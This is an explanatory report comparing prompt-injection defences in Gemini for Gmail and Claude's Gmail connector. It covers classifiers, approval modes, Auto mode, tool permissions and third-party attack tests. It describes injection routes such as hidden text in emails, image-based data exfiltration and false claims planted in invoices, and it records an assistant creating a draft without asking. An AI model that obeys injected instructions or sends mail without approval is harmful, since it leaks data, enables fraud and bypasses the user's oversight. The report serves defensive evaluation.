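| **Conditions of access** | | | | |
| Google, restricted Gmail scopes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
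| Microsoft, publisher verification and administrator consent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for replies | Recommended |
| **Voluntary guidance** | | | | |
| OWASP, language-model list (2025 text) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended for high-risk actions | Recommended |
| OWASP, agent list (goal hijack) | Recommended | Not mentioned | Recommended for high-impact actions | Recommended |
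| NCSC | Recommended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Recommended |
| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended for all external email | Recommended |
| NIST | Recommended | Listed as a general control | Raised in a request for comment | Recommended; required for most federal systems |

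## How far do current products implement these safeguards?

Because neither the law nor the mail providers require most of these safeguards, a buyer has to find out which ones each product has. A vendor's help page is usually good evidence of what a setting should do, but it's poor evidence of how often a detector catches an attack. A journalist or researcher who uses the product can report what one version did on one day. Only a test that repeats attacks many times can estimate how often a safeguard fails, and the result is more credible if someone other than the vendor ran the test.

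Google builds Gemini into Gmail, its own mail service, while Anthropic connects Claude to Gmail from outside, so the two assistants have different powers over the same mail. The table below compares only these two companies' products. It leaves out Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and dedicated email products such as Superhuman and Shortwave, but this is not a judgement on their safeguards.

### Google's five layers

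Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) covers the Gemini app and Gemini's features in Workspace, including Gmail. Google trained Gemini 2.5, its model at the time, on examples of attacks and added five layers of defense around the model.

**Detection.** Classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions. Depending on what they find, Gemini answers normally, leaves out the harmful item or gives no answer. Google tells Workspace users that if one of several emails contains malicious content, Gemini may refuse to summarise any of them. An accounts department would notice false alarms quickly, because one wrongly flagged newsletter could prevent a clerk from getting a summary of the whole morning's mail.

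Google was still rolling out the classifiers in June 2025, and it published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Google says in the post that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure describes Gmail's ordinary mail filters, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers detect prompt injection.

Google surrounds the content its assistant reads with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content, a technique it calls "security thought reinforcement". Similar reminders barely reduced the success of the email-specific attack by Wu and colleagues. Google's reminders are not the only defence, though, because they apply to content that has already passed its classifiers.

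**Images and links.** Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses, and Google says EchoLeak's image route therefore doesn't work against it. This rule is simpler than Copilot's list of trusted domains and, as described, would also have closed the image routes in SearchLeak and ReLeak. However, Google doesn't define "external". If the rule exempts Google's own domains, a relay on one of them could reopen the route.

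Gemini checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces a suspicious link with the words "suspicious link removed". This should work well against known phishing sites but is less suited to stopping leaks, because a new domain with no bad reputation can also receive private data in a web address.

Gemini may ask the user to confirm a risky action before taking it. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it found and waits for an answer. Google's post doesn't list the actions that always need confirmation, and it doesn't mention sending email.

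When a defence blocks something, the user sees a warning with a link to a help article. The warning doesn't stop an attack, but it lets the user know that somebody may have tried one, so the company can search other mailboxes for the same message.

The hidden-text attack on Gemini's email summaries became public a month after Google published this list. The false alert contained no image or link to remove, and summarizing an email doesn't require user confirmation. That left only the classifiers, the added instructions and the model's own training, which failed to stop the attack.

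That was one technique, tried while the classifiers were still new, and Google promised more defences later that year, so it doesn't show how Gemini performs in late 2026. The gap it exposed still matters for the supplier's invoice, because a false statement that the bank has verified the new account also works without a link, image or approval.

### Gemini Agent and Gemini Enterprise

Gemini Agent is an experimental feature that carries out multi-step tasks, such as sorting mail and drafting replies. In March 2026 Google offered it only in English, to adults in the United States with a personal account and an AI Ultra subscription. The clerk couldn't have used it with a work account, but it shows which safeguards Google adds when Gemini can take actions.

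Gemini Agent shows its plan before it starts, including the information it expects to share with websites. It asks before it sends messages, and it may hand control of its browser to the user when a site needs a password or payment details. Google warns that instructions in an email, a document or multimedia could still make the agent send the user's mail to an outside service without the user knowing. Google calls active supervision the most important protection, but this relies heavily on users, and people did poorly in the approval experiments.

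After a user disconnects Gmail from Gemini, Gemini Agent may still use Gmail in its live browser if someone asks it to. The browser keeps sign-in cookies for later sessions, so a user who wants to end the agent's access has to delete the saved browser data as well as disconnect the app.

Gemini Enterprise is a separate product for companies. According to Google Cloud, its Gmail connector requests scopes to read all mail, write drafts, send messages, change labels, and create or delete filters. Users grant these scopes when they authorise the connector. Someone who wants only summaries needs just the read scope, but the standard request also includes the scopes needed to send a message or create a filter that hides the real supplier's mail.

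### Did Claude send Gmail messages unseen?

In September 2026, Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* reported that when a user asks Claude to send an email, it writes and sends it before the user can see the text, unless the right setting is enabled. 9to5Google had also described the new feature as able to send a reply "sight-unseen". But Engadget's article also recommends keeping the default setting, under which Claude asks before sending.

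Claude's ability to send mail through Gmail was only weeks old. In July 2026, Anthropic's documentation page *Gmail* described a connector that could only search and read mail. That page may already have been out of date, because Michael and Roesner had seen Claude create an email draft in May or June. On 19 August, Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported that Claude could now send mail.

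Anthropic's help page supports Engadget's advice rather than its warning. On 29 October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* still said that Claude would ask by default before sending, replying to or forwarding an email. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes matching settings, with tools that only read mail starting on "Always allow" and those that write or delete starting on "Needs approval". So in September Claude could send an email without showing it to the user first if the user had allowed this, but not by default.

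On 22 October, Anthropic announced that "Auto mode" would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 27 November, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* described user approval as the default only "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send an email without asking unless an automated check flags it as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic says the check can miss risky actions. Engadget's warning was too strong when it appeared, but within about two months it fairly described many new sessions.

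Anthropic didn't list which apps "most" covers. Anthropic says that new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval, except in a side panel for Chrome. A clerk therefore can't tell from the name "Claude" whether a reply will wait for approval, and has to check the mode shown in the session.

Anthropic's *Release notes*, which run to 12 November, mention neither the new ability to send Gmail messages nor the new default, so a company relying on them would have missed both changes. The notes do record the equivalent change for Outlook on 7 July, when Claude gained tools to send mail and change mailbox settings through Microsoft 365. Before anyone could use those tools, a Microsoft Entra administrator had to consent to the new permissions and a Claude administrator had to switch the tools on.

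### Which setting decides whether a reply waits?

Claude has three modes, called "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". Each connector tool also has its own permission, and an organisation can limit both.

| Setting | What happens to a request to send |
|---|---|
| "Manually approve", with the default tool permission | The user approves or refuses it |
| "Automatically approve" (Auto mode), with the default tool permission | An automated check lets it through, blocks it or has Claude ask the user |
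| "Skip all approvals" | Nobody is asked and no automated check runs |
| Auto mode, with sending on "Always allow" | Nobody is asked, and the automated check may not run |
| Organisation requires approval | The user approves or refuses it, even in Auto mode |
| Organisation blocks sending | Claude can't send |

The fourth row is easy to miss. Anthropic says Auto mode doesn't screen connector tools set to "Always allow" unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. Anthropic doesn't say in its help pages whether the Gmail connector marks sending as destructive. Someone who chose "Always allow" in September to avoid constant requests could now have neither a person nor a classifier checking the replies.

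### How much does the automated check protect?

The published tests of Auto mode used Claude Code, not an email assistant. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto mode. In the same tests, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex.

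The result is more informative about the models than about the check. When Trajectory Labs let Anthropic's latest models act without the check or any approval, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the check had almost nothing left to stop. The attackers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, a true success rate of about 4% could still have produced no successes.

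Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo had shown Anthropic some of the attacks counted in the second figure. Anthropic cautions that the 7% figure doesn't apply to real use.

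The check is harder to apply to email than to coding sessions, where an attempt to send private files to an outsider is often suspicious in itself. A reply to a supplier is meant for an outsider, so the check would have to determine from the text whether a hint about another firm's price is appropriate. Neither test measured how well it does this.

Anthropic also justifies the change by pointing to how badly people review requests. It examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of Auto mode sessions, it found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic didn't assign people to a mode at random, so the two groups may have done different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm. The comparison gives some support to automated checks for programmers who approve dozens of commands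 an hour, but not much for someone who sends a dozen emails a day.

For email, Anthropic's safety advice is stricter than its new default, so a Team customer who wants to follow the advice has to change the default. *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's guide to Claude's functions for longer tasks, recommends manual approval when mistakes would be hard to undo, such as when sending messages. It also advises against scheduling tasks that send messages. Under the same guide, users are responsible for any message Claude sends for them.

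### What Claude can now do with the invoice

Until the autumn, Claude could not have read the supplier's invoice through Gmail. According to an older Anthropic page, it couldn't see images embedded in emails, and on 29 October the connector still gave it details about attachments but not their contents. By 27 November, Claude could open attachments of up to about 12 MB. The invoice's account number and any instruction hidden in the image can now reach the model.

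To open attachments in an ordinary chat, users must turn on code execution and file creation. An assistant that only needs to read an amount can therefore also run programs and create files, both of which researchers exploited in ReLeak. In Cowork, the code runs in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers that can't reach the company's network. Anthropic stresses that this isolation doesn't limit what Claude can read or do through connected apps. Anthropic's help pages don't explain whether the software re-encodes images, discards a PDF's hidden text layer or shows users the image the model received.

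Anthropic's *Gmail* directory page lists 24 tools for the connector, including tools to send, reply, forward, create filters and move messages to the trash. None permanently deletes messages, which fits Engadget's account. A clerk who only wants drafts needs very few of these tools, and there is little reason to give `create_filter` to an assistant that answers suppliers. The help page confirms that Google's consent screen mentions sending but doesn't list the exact permission scopes.

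As for input isolation, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse malicious instructions and says it scans all untrusted content entering the model's input. In Claude Code, if a scanner detects possible prompt injection, it adds a warning to the model's input before the model receives the content. If the email connector works the same way, the trials by Wu and colleagues suggest that the warning may not help much against a well-written false claim about the mailbox.

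Anthropic's Gmail and Cowork pages don't describe what happens to external images and links in Claude's answers. Cowork does limit another way data could leak, because its tool for fetching web pages can open only search results and addresses the user has shared. But a company's own restrictions on Cowork's internet access don't apply to that tool, to web search or to connectors, including Gmail.

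### What an organisation can restrict

Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* describes the most useful control. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everyone, and individual users can't override this. Anthropic's example is letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. The clerk's company could turn the connector into a draft-only assistant by blocking sending, forwarding and filters, though Anthropic's software would enforce the limit, not Google's.

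Claude can't open Gmail attachments if the organisation requires approval for reading email. A company that wants Claude to read attached invoices therefore has to let it read email without approval.

Owners can also remove Auto mode from the list of modes. If they only stop it from being the default, employees can still switch to it during a session. Since May 2026, Enterprise administrators have been able to allow different connector tools for different roles, so the accounts department could have fewer than the sales team. Enterprise owners can stop employees from connecting services on the company's verified domains to Claude accounts outside the organisation. This prevents a clerk from connecting work mail to a personal account, where none of the company's restrictions would apply.

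For monitoring, Team and Enterprise owners can send records of Cowork activity to their own security systems.

### The products compared

The entries in the first eight rows are vendors' own statements. "Not documented" means that the vendor pages named above don't include this information for that product, though another page might.

| Question | Gemini in Gmail | Gemini Agent | Claude's Gmail connection |
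|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documentation | June 2025, plus an undated help page | March 2026 | 27 November 2026, plus undated help pages |
| Reads attached images? | Not documented | Not documented | Opens attachments up to about 12 MB; treatment of images not documented |
| Can it send? | Not documented | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Approval before sending by default? | Not documented for email | Yes, with a "Confirm all" button | Yes in manual mode; no in Auto mode, now the default for new sessions in most apps on Pro, Max and Team |
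| Access | Not documented | Connected apps and a browser that stays signed in | 24 tools, including sending and filters; exact scopes not documented |
| Input defences | Training, classifiers, added instructions | Refusal of some harmful requests; others not documented | Training, classifiers |
| External images and links | Doesn't display external images; removes suspicious links | Not documented separately | Not documented |
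| Administrator controls | Not documented | Unavailable on work accounts | Can block or require approval for each tool |
| Observed by outsiders | Hidden text altered a summary, July 2025 | No observation described above | Created a draft without asking, May or June 2026 |
| Independent attack test | Model only | Model only | Model and Claude Code only |

Vendors describe the controls on whether the assistant may act much more precisely than they describe what happens to content. None of the vendor pages describes a check on where the information in a reply came from, so the clerk or a classifier would have to notice if a draft hinted at a competitor's price.

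Approval is also becoming less dependable as a default. Google's agent lets users confirm several actions with one click, and Anthropic has moved many users to an automated reviewer. The strongest safeguard in the table is an organisation's ability to block Claude from sending email, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the clerk's attention. It is available only on Team and Enterprise plans, and an owner has to turn it on.

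The last row of the table has the weakest evidence. Gray Swan tested models and Trajectory Labs tested a programming tool, so neither measured how often a hostile email causes one of these products to write a bad reply.

An accurate description of a product's safeguards can be out of date within weeks. Between August and November 2026, Claude's Gmail connector gained the ability to send email, a new default approval setting and access to attachments. A company that approved the connector in July based on Anthropic's documentation would have approved a product that could only search and read email. Blocking every tool that a task doesn't need and checking the tool list every month would give the company some protection against similar changes.
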